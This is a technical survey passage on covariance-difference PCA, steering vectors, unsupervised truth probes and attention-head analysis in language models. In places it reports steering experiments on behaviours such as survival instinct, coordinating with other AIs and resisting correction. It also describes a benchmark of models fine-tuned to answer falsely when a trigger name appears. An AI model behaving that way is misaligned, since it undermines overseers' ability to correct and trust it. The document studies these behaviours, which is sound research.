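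That may seem odd, since covariance-difference PCA can miss a difference in means altogether. The reason lies in what each method compares. When y is a class label, each class is a slice, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, explain. For two classes of equal size, the pooled covariance is the average of Σ_A and Σ_B plus δδᵀ/4. Whitening makes this sum equal to the identity matrix I, and the matrix that the variance method analyses becomes

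½(I − Σ_A)² + ½(I − Σ_B)² = ¼ΔΣ² + (|δ|²/16)δδᵀ.

The covariance difference and the mean difference both appear on the right. A gap between the means inflates the pooled covariance, so the variance of each class along that direction looks unusually small by comparison. Covariance-difference PCA compares the two classes only with each other, so this effect cancels.

| Axis | Sliced inverse regression | Sliced average variance estimation |
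|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 |

In the four-axis example, the variance method ranks the axes 3, 4, 2, 1, the same order as the accuracies given earlier. But its eigenvalues are never negative, so they don't show which set varies more. The mean method finds only axis 3. Olorede and Yahya (2019) point out in *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* that this method can never find more directions than the number of slices minus one, so with two classes it can find at most one.

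According to *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017), the broader method does worse than the mean method when samples are few, because the covariance within each slice is hard to estimate. Li and Zhu found that it is also more sensitive to the number of slices when y is continuous, though this doesn't matter for two fixed classes. *Sliced Average Variance Estimation for Multivariate Time Series* (2018) recommends using both methods, the mean method to find linear relationships and the broader method to find the rest. Whitening is also an obstacle to using the broader method on language models, as it is for the ratio methods.

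### Evidence from language models

Experiments on steering vectors have tested PCA methods on concepts that mostly shift the mean. None used a covariance difference, so they are only indirect evidence about covariance-difference PCA.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared ways of building a steering vector from pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. They tested seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, always at layer 13, and chose the strength of each vector on separate validation questions. Each cell in the table shows how often, as a percentage, the model chose the answer showing the behaviour, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted. A good vector gives a high first number and a low second one.

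| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA on paired differences | PCA on all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 |
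| Wealth seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 |

The mean difference did best in both directions on every behaviour. For corrigibility, adding and subtracting the first component of all activations both gave 62%, so this vector had almost no effect on the choice. A wrong sign can't explain this, because it would only swap the two numbers.

Im and Li explain the result with an idealised case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly. The paired differences are all identical, so they have no variance and their first principal component is undefined. PCA on all activations fails because other directions can vary more than the gap between the means, which adds only a quarter of its squared length to the pooled variance when the sets are the same size. When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations,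 the two kinds of answer differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the direction from PCA on paired differences.

They also prove that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner, but this does not guarantee the best behaviour. On corrigibility questions where the model already preferred the right answer, adding the mean difference cut the average probability of that answer by 44 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for PCA on paired differences. In open-ended answers scored by GPT-4, the mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and a vector from a linear classifier had the largest on the other three, so neither PCA method came first on any.

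### When centring removes the concept

The repeng library, whose randomised solver gave different vectors on identical data, could also remove the concept it was meant to find. bamdad paired a fixed positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with prompts about other words. The average paired difference is the activation for oceans minus the average activation for the other words, which is the concept vector. PCA first subtracts this average, so only the variation among the other words remains.

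At every layer, the returned direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. When bamdad split the data in half, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. The fault occurs only when the positive prompt is constant, and bamdad makes no claim about repeng's normal use, in which both prompts vary.

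Covariance-difference PCA would do no better on this data, but the signs of its eigenvalues would indicate a problem. A contains a single repeated activation, so Σ_A is zero and ΔΣ = −Σ_B. No eigenvalue can be positive, and the most negative one belongs to the same component of the negative prompts. Nonzero eigenvalues that all have the same sign are therefore a reason to check whether one set varies at all.

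One remedy for PCA on paired differences is to multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random before running PCA. Beaglehole and colleagues describe this step in their account of the method. If the differences have mean δ and covariance C, the random signs make the expected mean zero, and the covariance becomes

C + δδᵀ.

Flipping the signs of some differences turns the shift into variance. In Im and Li's idealised case, half of the differences become −δ and the rest stay at δ, so all the points lie on one line and PCA recovers its direction. Leaving out the centring step has the same effect on average.

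The remedy works only if the shift is large compared with the other variation. In the four-axis example, the signs raise the variance of the paired differences along axis 3 from 2 to 38. Axis 1 still comes first when the pairs are unrelated, with a variance of 190, but matching the pairs closely on axis 1 reduces its variance to 2.2 and puts axis 3 first. Experimental results are also mixed. LAT, a method of this kind from Zou and colleagues, scored 77.3% against 92.0% for linear regression on the question-and-answer part of HaluEval, and 54.5% against 62.6% on FAVA. It scored slightly higher than linear regression on the general part of HaluEval, with 80.1% against 78.6%.

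Measuring both sets from B's mean would add the same δδᵀ term to the covariance difference, but a reader couldn't then tell how much of an eigenvalue came from the shift rather than the change in spread. It is clearer to leave the covariance difference unchanged and report δ separately.

### How to check for a missed concept

Reporting δ takes almost no extra work, since centring already computes the means. Its length alone doesn't show that the true means differ, because sampling noise makes it positive even when they are equal. With 500 activations per set, 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each dimension, noise alone gives δ a length of about 4. The two sets would then look about four standard deviations apart along δ, even though they came from the same source.

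The separation therefore has to be measured on held-out data. The researcher calculates δ on half of the prompts, projects the other half onto it, and divides the gap between the two projected means by the within-set standard deviation. The gap would be close to zero in the pure-noise example and about 6 on axis 3.

The remaining number is the angle between δ and the leading variance-change directions. A convenient measure is the share of δ's squared length that lies in the subspace they span. For ten directions in 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's share would be about 0.2%.

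| Do the held-out sets separate along δ? | Does δ lie near the leading directions? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mean-level concept that covariance-difference PCA missed |
| Yes | Yes | A concept present in only part of one set, or one that changes mean and spread along the same line |
| No | Either | No clear shift in the mean; any change in spread that holds up on held-out data needs a squared readout |

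A histogram of A's projections onto δ can help with the middle row, because an on/off concept present in half of A should produce two peaks.

Poor separation along δ doesn't quite rule out a mean-level concept, since δ may also have a component along a direction of high variance. If the means in the four-axis example differed by 6 on both axis 1 and axis 3, δ would point halfway between those axes. The sets would be only 1.2 standard deviations apart along δ, and a threshold would classify 73% of activations correctly, even though axis 3 alone separates the sets almost perfectly. A regularised linear probe can put most of its weight on axis 3. If its logistic loss on held-out data is clearly lower than a constant predictor's, the means must differ, by the theorem in *LEACE*.

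## Recovering known features: truth probes and attention heads

Researchers can check whether subtracting covariance matrices recovers a feature when they already know the feature's value for every text. Three studies have tried this in language models. Two looked for the truth of statements, and one for the features that attention heads use to match one token with another. Unlike the plain difference ΔΣ = Σ_A − Σ_B, all three methods use information about which activations belong together, such as those of a statement and its negation.

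### Why truth counts as variance

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a linear probe for truth without labels. It runs a model on each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities of being true that add up to 1 and are far from one half. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

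The "Yes" versions form one set of activations and the "No" versions another. Burns and colleagues centre each set on its own mean, as covariance-difference PCA does, to remove the most obvious difference between the sets, which is the final word. Truth still varies within each set after centring, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others. If all the "Yes" versions were true, centring would remove truth too.

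Suppose a true statement's activation contains an extra vector t and a false statement's contains −t. The formula for a mix of two topics then applies, with a gap of 2|t|. The variance along t in each set is |t|² when half the statements are true, and it falls to zero when all are true or all are false.

Plain covariance-difference PCA on the "Yes" and "No" activations would miss the truth direction, because the variance along it is the same in both sets. If the correct answers are evenly split between "Yes" and "No", the mean-difference vector would miss it too, because it would reflect only the final word. To find truth without labels, a method needs to use the pairing between each "Yes" activation and its matching "No".

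Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that balancing a dataset requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without. In its experiments, performance fell considerably once the split between answers reached 20/80 on IMDB film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

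Later results fit this explanation only in part. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. Compared with training on a balanced set, both Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA on paired differences did much worse with only correct solutions, as expected, but about as well or better with only incorrect ones. One possible reason is that the length of t varies. If a model represents some mistakes more clearly than others, truth keeps some of its variance even when every label is the same.

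### An eigenproblem for pairs

Contrast-Consistent Search minimises the sum of two losses. The consistency loss penalises contrast pairs whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is near 0. Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss because a probe could otherwise minimise the consistency loss by always outputting 0.5.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence loss does more than block the trivial solution. On five datasets where the full method works well, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had average accuracies of 81% to 100%, while those trained on the consistency loss alone had 60% to 70%. Blocking the trivial solution in other ways didn't fix the consistency loss, because it favours directions along which the activations hardly vary. Both probabilities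 are then close to 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss favours directions of high variance, including some that have nothing to do with truth.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary in the first place. Write X⁺ and X⁻ for the centred activations on the two versions, with one row per pair. The rows of D = X⁺ − X⁻ are the paired differences and those of C = X⁺ + X⁻ are the paired sums. X contains the rows of both X⁺ and X⁻. Their method takes the eigenvectors of

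DᵀD − XᵀX,

so it subtracts the variance of the single activations from the variance of the paired differences. By the paired-difference identity, the variances of the two sets cancel, leaving

−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺).

Starting from the sums, CᵀC − XᵀX gives the same matrix with the opposite sign. The eigenvectors are therefore the same, in reverse order.

A hypothetical example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose three properties vary in each set. Truth has a variance of 4 and has opposite values in the two members of a pair. Topic has a variance of 100 and is the same in both members. A third property has a variance of 50, and its values in the two members are unrelated. The entries are per pair.

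| Property | Paired differences | Single activations, both members added | Differences minus singles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (reversed) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Topic (shared) | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Third property (unrelated) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Ordinary PCA on all the activations would rank topic first. PCA on paired differences removes topic but ranks the third property first because it varies so much. After subtracting the covariances, truth is the only property with a positive value.

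In covariance-difference PCA terms, the paired differences are the target set and the single activations are the background. The contrast weight is 2 because Schouten and Bloem sum over rows instead of averaging, and X has twice as many rows as D. This weight makes the unrelated property cancel exactly. With averages and a weight of 1, the unrelated property would have a value of 100 − 50 = 50, and truth would have a value of 16 − 4 = 12.

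The signs of the eigenvalues also mean something different than they do for ΔΣ. Members of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides along a direction with a positive eigenvalue, and on the same side along one with a negative eigenvalue. Neither sign shows whether the "Yes" set is more spread out than the "No" set.

### Accuracy on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem tested the eigenproblem on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using nine datasets and two token positions, the answer itself and the full stop after it. They trained Contrast-Consistent Search from 30 random starting points for each dataset and position, whereas the eigenproblem needs no starting point and gives one solution. The table shows percentage accuracy at the full stop. The last two columns give results for the subtraction above and for a version that divides the same two variances instead.

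| Dataset | Contrast-Consistent Search, median (range) | PCA on paired differences | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 | 90 |
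| SNLI | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 | 56 |

Wherever Contrast-Consistent Search gave stable results, solving the eigenproblem matched it to within about two percentage points. On EntailmentBank, a set of science statements, Contrast-Consistent Search scored between 48% and 94% depending on its starting point, with a median of 93%. Solving the eigenproblem scored 89%, and this result doesn't depend on a starting point.

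The clearest gains are over PCA on paired differences, whose first component was close to guessing on number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews. A later component did capture truth in each case. The second was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for number comparisons. Someone with labels could have picked out the right component, but a method that puts truth in the first component is much more useful when there are no labels.

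The eigenproblem's advantage over PCA on paired differences depends on the token. At the answer token, PCA scored 94% to 100% on these three datasets, as good as the eigenproblem. Schouten and Bloem observe that truth is often one of the leading sources of variance at that position, so there is less for the subtraction to remove.

At the full stop, the difference and the ratio scored within two percentage points of each other on every dataset. The largest gap at either position was at the answer token on SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the difference scored 82% and the ratio 73%. These results suggest that the choice between them often matters little, though only for paired data. The ratio here can't exceed 2, its value when the members of every pair are exact opposites, so a direction with tiny variance can't get the enormous score it could get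 from an ordinary variance ratio.

Schouten and Bloem had hoped that sums and differences would lead to two separate directions, one that best classifies statements and one along which to move a true statement's activation to make it look false. These directions differ if truth overlaps with another feature. But the sums and the differences give the same eigenvectors, and the ratio forms share this property, so the method has to treat the two directions as one.

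### When truth comes second

COPA, short for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests commonsense reasoning about causes and effects. Each item describes an event, such as a host serving dinner, and offers two possible causes or effects. The two prompts in a pair differ only in which option they contain as the selected answer, and the true prompt is the one with the more plausible option.

No method's leading direction did much better than guessing on this dataset. But at the answer token, Contrast-Consistent Search reached 68% from its best starting point, which suggested that the model did represent the answer. Schouten and Bloem then looked at the eigenvalues. One was clearly larger than the rest for Amazon reviews, while two stood out for COPA, as if two features reversed within the pairs.

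In the pairs with the most extreme projections, the first direction separated unpleasant choices from pleasant ones. In an item where a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In another, where a man pushed into a queue, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. In many items the two choices differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, and the model's activations reflected the sentiment more strongly. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

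This example illustrates why it helps to have the whole list of directions. It is weaker evidence for the subtraction itself, because the second component from PCA on paired differences was 71% accurate on the same data. The sentiment label is based on reading extreme examples, which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed to be an unreliable test, although the contrast between the two ends is easy to see here.

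For several other datasets, the eigenvalues fell off gradually, with no clear gap after the first. Schouten and Bloem found that these were the datasets on which the results of Contrast-Consistent Search depended most on its starting point. A gradual decline, which can be seen without labels, is therefore a useful warning that the pairs differ in more than one way. However, a single large eigenvalue doesn't show that the pairs differ in truth rather than in some other feature.

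Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the losses of Contrast-Consistent Search can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For any such property, both losses are zero for a probe that assigns probability 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of each question that has the property, and the reverse for each question that lacks it. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations contain the exclusive-or of the property and the answer, so the proof doesn't show that such probes arise in practice.

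Unsupervised probes meant to find truth can learn other features instead. "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about IMDB reviews and training probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. PCA on paired differences sorted the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Contrast-Consistent Search did the same from many of its starting points. In a second experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

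Canavan and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer model. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Neither study tested the eigenproblem, but it should have the same weakness because it also ranks directions by how strongly the members of a pair differ.

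Schouten and Bloem also used the method to look for two known features at once. They wrote each statement about a city in four versions, affirmative or negated and with the right or wrong country, and formed all six pairs. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation. The first two directions play the roles of t_G and t_P, the general and polarity-dependent truth directions of Bürger and colleagues. Schouten and Bloem found them without fitting a regression to labels, though they had to know in advance which versions to write.

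### Paraphrases as the background

A team at EleutherAI tried another background in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024. A probe that tracks truth should give a statement the same score however it is worded, so the team wrote several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation, and penalised directions along which activations vary between paraphrases of the same statement.

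The method's name, VINC-S, stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, which are the four terms of a weighted sum:

αA_var + βA_inv + γA_neg + σA_sup.

The truth direction is the leading eigenvector of a weighted sum of four terms, with nonnegative weights. The first term is the covariance matrix of the statements' activations plus that of the negations' activations, after averaging the activations over the paraphrases of each statement or negation. The second is minus the average covariance among the paraphrases of a single statement. The third is minus the cross-covariance between statements and negations. The fourth is the covariance matrix of two points, the mean activations of true and false examples, so it is proportional to δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between those means.

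Setting α and β to 1 and the other two weights to 0 comes closest to ΔΣ. The target is then the variation between statements, and the background is the variation in wording. Subtracting this background removes only some of the irrelevant variation. A direction that tracks sentence length would score low if paraphrases differ in length about as much as separate statements do. Topic would not cancel, because every paraphrase of a statement has the same topic. The third term cancels topic, because a statement and its negation share one. With α and γ equal and the other weights at 0, the method becomes PCA on the paired differences of the averages.

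The test used the Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 tasks. For each task, a model is fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears. The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". To do well, a probe has to track what is true even when the model's answer is false.

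| Method | AUROC on Bob's harder questions |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the means of true and false statements | 0.63 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.611 |

These scores are averages over all layers and tasks, and chance is 0.5. The best settings all included the variance term and left out the third term, for negation. Their lead over the difference in means is less than 0.02, and the team found them by trying many weights on the same benchmark, which tends to overstate the best score. At the earliest layer where a probe could recover most of the available information, nearly every setting that included the variance term worked equally well.

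The paraphrase term, the part of VINC-S that resembles a covariance difference, contributed little, and the team concluded that it might be slightly useful. The simple variance term mattered more, although they had expected it to be useless because nothing about truth implies high variance. The negation term was harmful on average across layers. Part of the reason may be that the team scored each question by the difference between the probe's outputs on the two members of the pair. That subtraction already cancels the effect of topic, so the negation term is less needed.

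The team says the project's experiments were largely unsuccessful and failed to show that any of the methods generalises predictably better. They also mention a weakness in the test. They took activations at the answer token, but the benchmark's models had been fine-tuned on prompts that stop before the answer, so the probes used unusual activations.

### Matching queries with keys

The third study is the work on attention by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, whose method subtracts one query-key covariance matrix from another. For a query q and a key k, the attention score is the inner product of the two vectors, and the method averages the matrix qkᵀ separately over pairs that agree and pairs that disagree on a chosen feature:

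ΔC = E[qkᵀ | agree] − E[qkᵀ | disagree].

If a feature can be either 1 or −1, the product of the query's value and the key's value is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so the feature contributes 2 to the difference.

Neither ΔΣ nor a mean-difference vector would find this feature from the keys alone, because the keys take the values 1 and −1 equally often whether they agree or disagree with their queries. As with truth, the information is in how the vectors are paired.

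ΔC relates two different kinds of vector, so it is not symmetric, and Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition instead of eigendecomposition. This gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys. They also depart from ΔΣ by not subtracting any means. *PRISM-Δ*, which applies a similar decomposition to keys and values, doesn't subtract them either.

### A task with known answers

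To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained a single attention head on artificial data. Each example contained 16 items, each with two hidden features and one of ten labels. A separate selector vector had the same two features as one of the items, and the head had to attend to that item and return its label. Each feature consisted of several independent numbers. The researchers chose how many, so they knew the correct rank of ΔC, which is the number of dimensions the feature needs.

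The researchers estimated the rank by counting how many singular values it took for their squares to reach 99% of the total sum of squares. The estimate was right as long as the two features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had (8 or 16). The method also recovered the shape of the features. A feature made of three numbers, each 1 or −1, has eight possible values, which form the corners of a cube. When the researchers projected queries and keys onto the directions they had found, both clustered at the corners of a cube, and matching queries and keys shared a corner.

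To test whether the head uses these directions, the researchers swapped the feature between two keys. If P is the projection onto the feature's subspace, the key of the correct item becomes

k + P(k′ − k),

where k′ is the key of another item, which receives the first key's component in exchange. Over 51,200 test examples, swapping both features moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping within random subspaces of the same size moved far less. This comparison is most informative when the features occupy a small part of the space. As their combined size approaches the head's full dimension, a random swap exchanges nearly the whole key and also moves most of the attention.

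When the two features needed more dimensions than the head had, the estimated ranks were wrong because the features overlapped. This problem cannot be detected from the head's accuracy, which was about 99% in all settings except the 8-dimensional heads with continuous features, where it was around 85%.

### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, starting with filter heads. These heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Using 2,000 prompts, they chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each of five categories, they compared keys from items in the category with keys from the other items. Every ΔC had rank 1, so each category needed only one direction.

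A difference in mean keys could produce the same result. All the queries for one category represent the same category, and if they were all the same vector q, ΔC would equal qδᵀ, which has rank 1. Here δ is the difference between the two groups' mean keys. Because the method doesn't centre the vectors, ΔC includes shifts in the average key as well as changes in how queries and keys vary together. For these heads, a mean-difference vector might have found much the same key directions.

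The directions affect attention. In 1,000 test prompts, swapping the components of two keys within the five-dimensional subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another category. Swapping components within random five-dimensional subspaces had much less effect. Some attention stayed on the original item, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the heads also use unidentified features.

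The second experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine lettered boxes and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. Earlier research had found that models can answer in at least two ways, by remembering that the jam came second in the list or by looking up the jam itself. To isolate the first method, Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of the objects between prompts while always asking about the same object, and compared the box in the matching position with the other boxes. To isolate the second method, they compared the box of the object the prompt asked about with the box of a different object, which a copy of the prompt asked about instead.

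Among the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, position usually needed two or three dimensions and the object's identity needed nine or ten. Swapping either component between two keys moved part of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers tested the position directions with questions about objects they had not asked about when computing ΔC, so the directions were not specific to one object.

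Ordinary PCA on the keys and queries also showed position in its first few components, so the subtraction wasn't necessary to find that feature. But the subtraction did show how many dimensions encode position, and it located the object's identity, which PCA would have revealed only after a search through many combinations of components.

An attention score is linear in the query, so it splits exactly into a part due to position, a part due to the object's identity and a remainder. In one example, Lee and colleagues found that identity contributed more than position and that part of the score remained unexplained. They caution that identity may have contributed more because its subspace is larger. If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first.

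They ran the same swaps on filter heads and box-finding heads in Qwen 3-4B Instruct, a smaller model from another developer, and charted how much attention moved. In both models, the researchers had to choose the feature before they could sort the pairs into agreeing and disagreeing ones. They leave the search for unknown features to future work, and expect it to be difficult partly because several features can lead a head to attend to the same token.

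## Filtering a steering vector through a contrastive subspace

The studies of truth and attention used covariances to find where a model represents a feature. Covariances can also help steer a model, although a direction whose variance differs between two sets of activations makes a poor steering vector by itself.

One reason not to use the leading direction itself as a steering vector is that neither sign may give the desired effect. When A holds mixed film reviews and B holds lukewarm ones, the leading direction runs from hostility to praise. Adding it pushes the text towards praise and subtracting it pushes the text towards hostility, but both are typical of A, so neither makes the text more like A. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, chooses the sign of a principal component so that the positive examples have a higher average projection than the negative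 ones. This rule needs the means to differ, but the mixed and lukewarm reviews have the same mean, so sampling noise would decide the sign.

A direction with a large variance difference may also do little to separate the sets, like axis 1 in the four-axis example, where the best rule was right only 51% of the time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, ordinary PCA on texts that contain a concept, for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The first principal component averaged 0.105, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference. As detectors of the concepts, the same directions had AUROCs of 0.652 and 0.942. PCA on one set has no background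 to subtract, so this is only indirect evidence about ΔΣ, but it agrees with the comparison by Im and Li, in which the mean difference also did better than PCA.

### Projecting the mean difference

The mean difference has a sign, but it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, such as topic or style. Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method of Xenos and colleagues, starts from a difference in means and uses covariances to decide which parts of it to keep. It works with several classes of text at once, such as texts expressing different emotions, and builds a separate vector for each target class:

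1. Average each prompt's activations over its tokens at one layer, and compute the mean of each class.
2. Average the class means to get the grand mean, and measure every activation from there. Write δ_c for the mean of class c minus the grand mean.
3. Compute each class's scatter about the grand mean, S_c.
4. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter S_t, and keep the k leading eigenvectors of the result as the columns of a matrix W.
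5. Project the target's displacement δ_t onto the subspace they span, which gives the steering vector WWᵀδ_t.

The number r is a contrast weight. By the identity for a change of origin, the scatter of each class is

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

so the method deliberately keeps the mean that covariance-difference PCA removes.

The projection also solves the sign problem. Reversing an eigenvector leaves WWᵀ unchanged, and the steering vector never points away from the target's mean because its inner product with δ_t is |Wᵀδ_t|², which can't be negative.

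During generation, the method rescales the projected vector to a chosen fraction of the length of each token's activation and adds it to that activation. This makes one setting usable across layers and models, but the added vector has the same length whether the projection kept 1% of δ_t's squared length or all of it. The share kept is therefore worth checking.

### How much of the mean survives

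With only two classes, A and B, the grand mean is the midpoint of the two means. A's displacement is then δ/2 and B's is −δ/2, so both scatters contain the same extra term, δδᵀ/4, and

S_A − rS_B = Σ_A − rΣ_B + ((1 − r)/4)δδᵀ.

At r = 1 the mean term vanishes, leaving ΔΣ. This follows from the definitions and is not a finding of Xenos and colleagues. The term favours the mean-difference direction when r is below 1 and penalises it when r is above 1.

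In the four-axis example, δ has length 6 and lies along axis 3, so the mean term adds 9(1 − r) there. The table gives the value on axis 3 and its rank among the four axes, first for the method's scatter matrices and then for covariance matrices alone.

| r | Axis 3, using scatter | Rank | Axis 3, using covariance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Tied for 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
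| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −10 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | −90 | 3 | −9 | 2 |

At r = 1, the first two eigenvectors are axes 1 and 2, both perpendicular to δ. The projection of δ would be exactly zero with k = 2 and δ itself with k = 3. On real data, the projection at k = 2 would be a short vector of mostly sampling noise, which the rescaling step would then stretch to full strength.

The mean term is harder to cancel when there are more classes. The displacements of all C classes add up to zero, so along δ_t the other classes lie, on average, |δ_t|/(C − 1) behind the grand mean. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the mean term along δ_t is at most

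|δ_t|²(1 − r/(C − 1)²).

With seven classes and r = 1, up to 35/36 of |δ_t|² can survive the filter. The surviving fraction reaches this limit when the means of the other classes all have the same projection onto δ_t, and is smaller when their projections are spread out. With many classes, the filter can therefore depend heavily on the positions of the means even at r = 1.

### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes an unwanted topic. For ten AxBench concepts, they compared the skewed training set, in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic group, with a set of the same size that had the natural mix of topics. On the skewed set, projection lowered the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071.

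Without projection, the AxBench steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. Projection raised the skewed-set score to 0.543. For comparison, the researchers used topic labels to remove the topic direction from the unprojected vector, which raised the score to 0.583. Projection therefore achieved about 86% of the improvement that the labels gave, without using any labels.

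The choice of r probably matters a great deal. Suppose 90% of the target's texts are about some topic, as are 20% of the texts in each of many other classes, and a gap g separates texts on the topic from the rest. The grand mean then lies near the 20% point. Along the gap, the target's variance is 0.09g² and its squared displacement is 0.49g², for a scatter of 0.58g², compared with 0.16g² in the other classes. The topic would keep a positive value unless r exceeded about 3.6. With covariances alone, the value at r = 1 would be 0.09g² − 0.16g², which is already negative. Keeping the mean makes an unwanted topic harder to remove in this case, because the filter doesn't distinguish a displacement due to the topic from one due to the concept.

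### Two earlier methods

Researchers had used similar matrices before. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, looked for separate subspaces for nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. For each part of speech, they maximised

(1 − λ) × (its scatter) − λ × (the summed scatter of the other three),

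and used the leading eigenvectors, with λ = 1/2 throughout. Summing instead of averaging makes this equivalent to r = 3 when the classes are the same size. CLIP's vectors all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. The researchers therefore mapped them onto a flat space touching the sphere at the overall mean, which again keeps each class's position in the calculation.

They used the subspaces to isolate or remove attributes, not to steer a language model. Projecting images onto the noun subspace improved zero-shot classification on 14 of 15 datasets, though by less than 2 percentage points on 12 of them. Removing the adjective component from the text representation of an artist's name made an image generator produce pictures of the artist instead of imitations of the artist's work.

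*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces spectral editing, which changes a language model's activations by projecting them rather than adding a fixed vector. The method computes two cross-covariance matrices, one between the model's ordinary activations and those for good answers, and one between the ordinary activations and those for bad answers. Singular value decomposition of the first matrix gives the directions that vary most with the good answers, and decomposition of the second gives those that vary least with the bad ones. During generation, the method projects each activation onto both sets of directions, adds the two projections and rescales the result. Because it never subtracts one matrix from the other, the first projection keeps directions that vary strongly with both kinds of answer.

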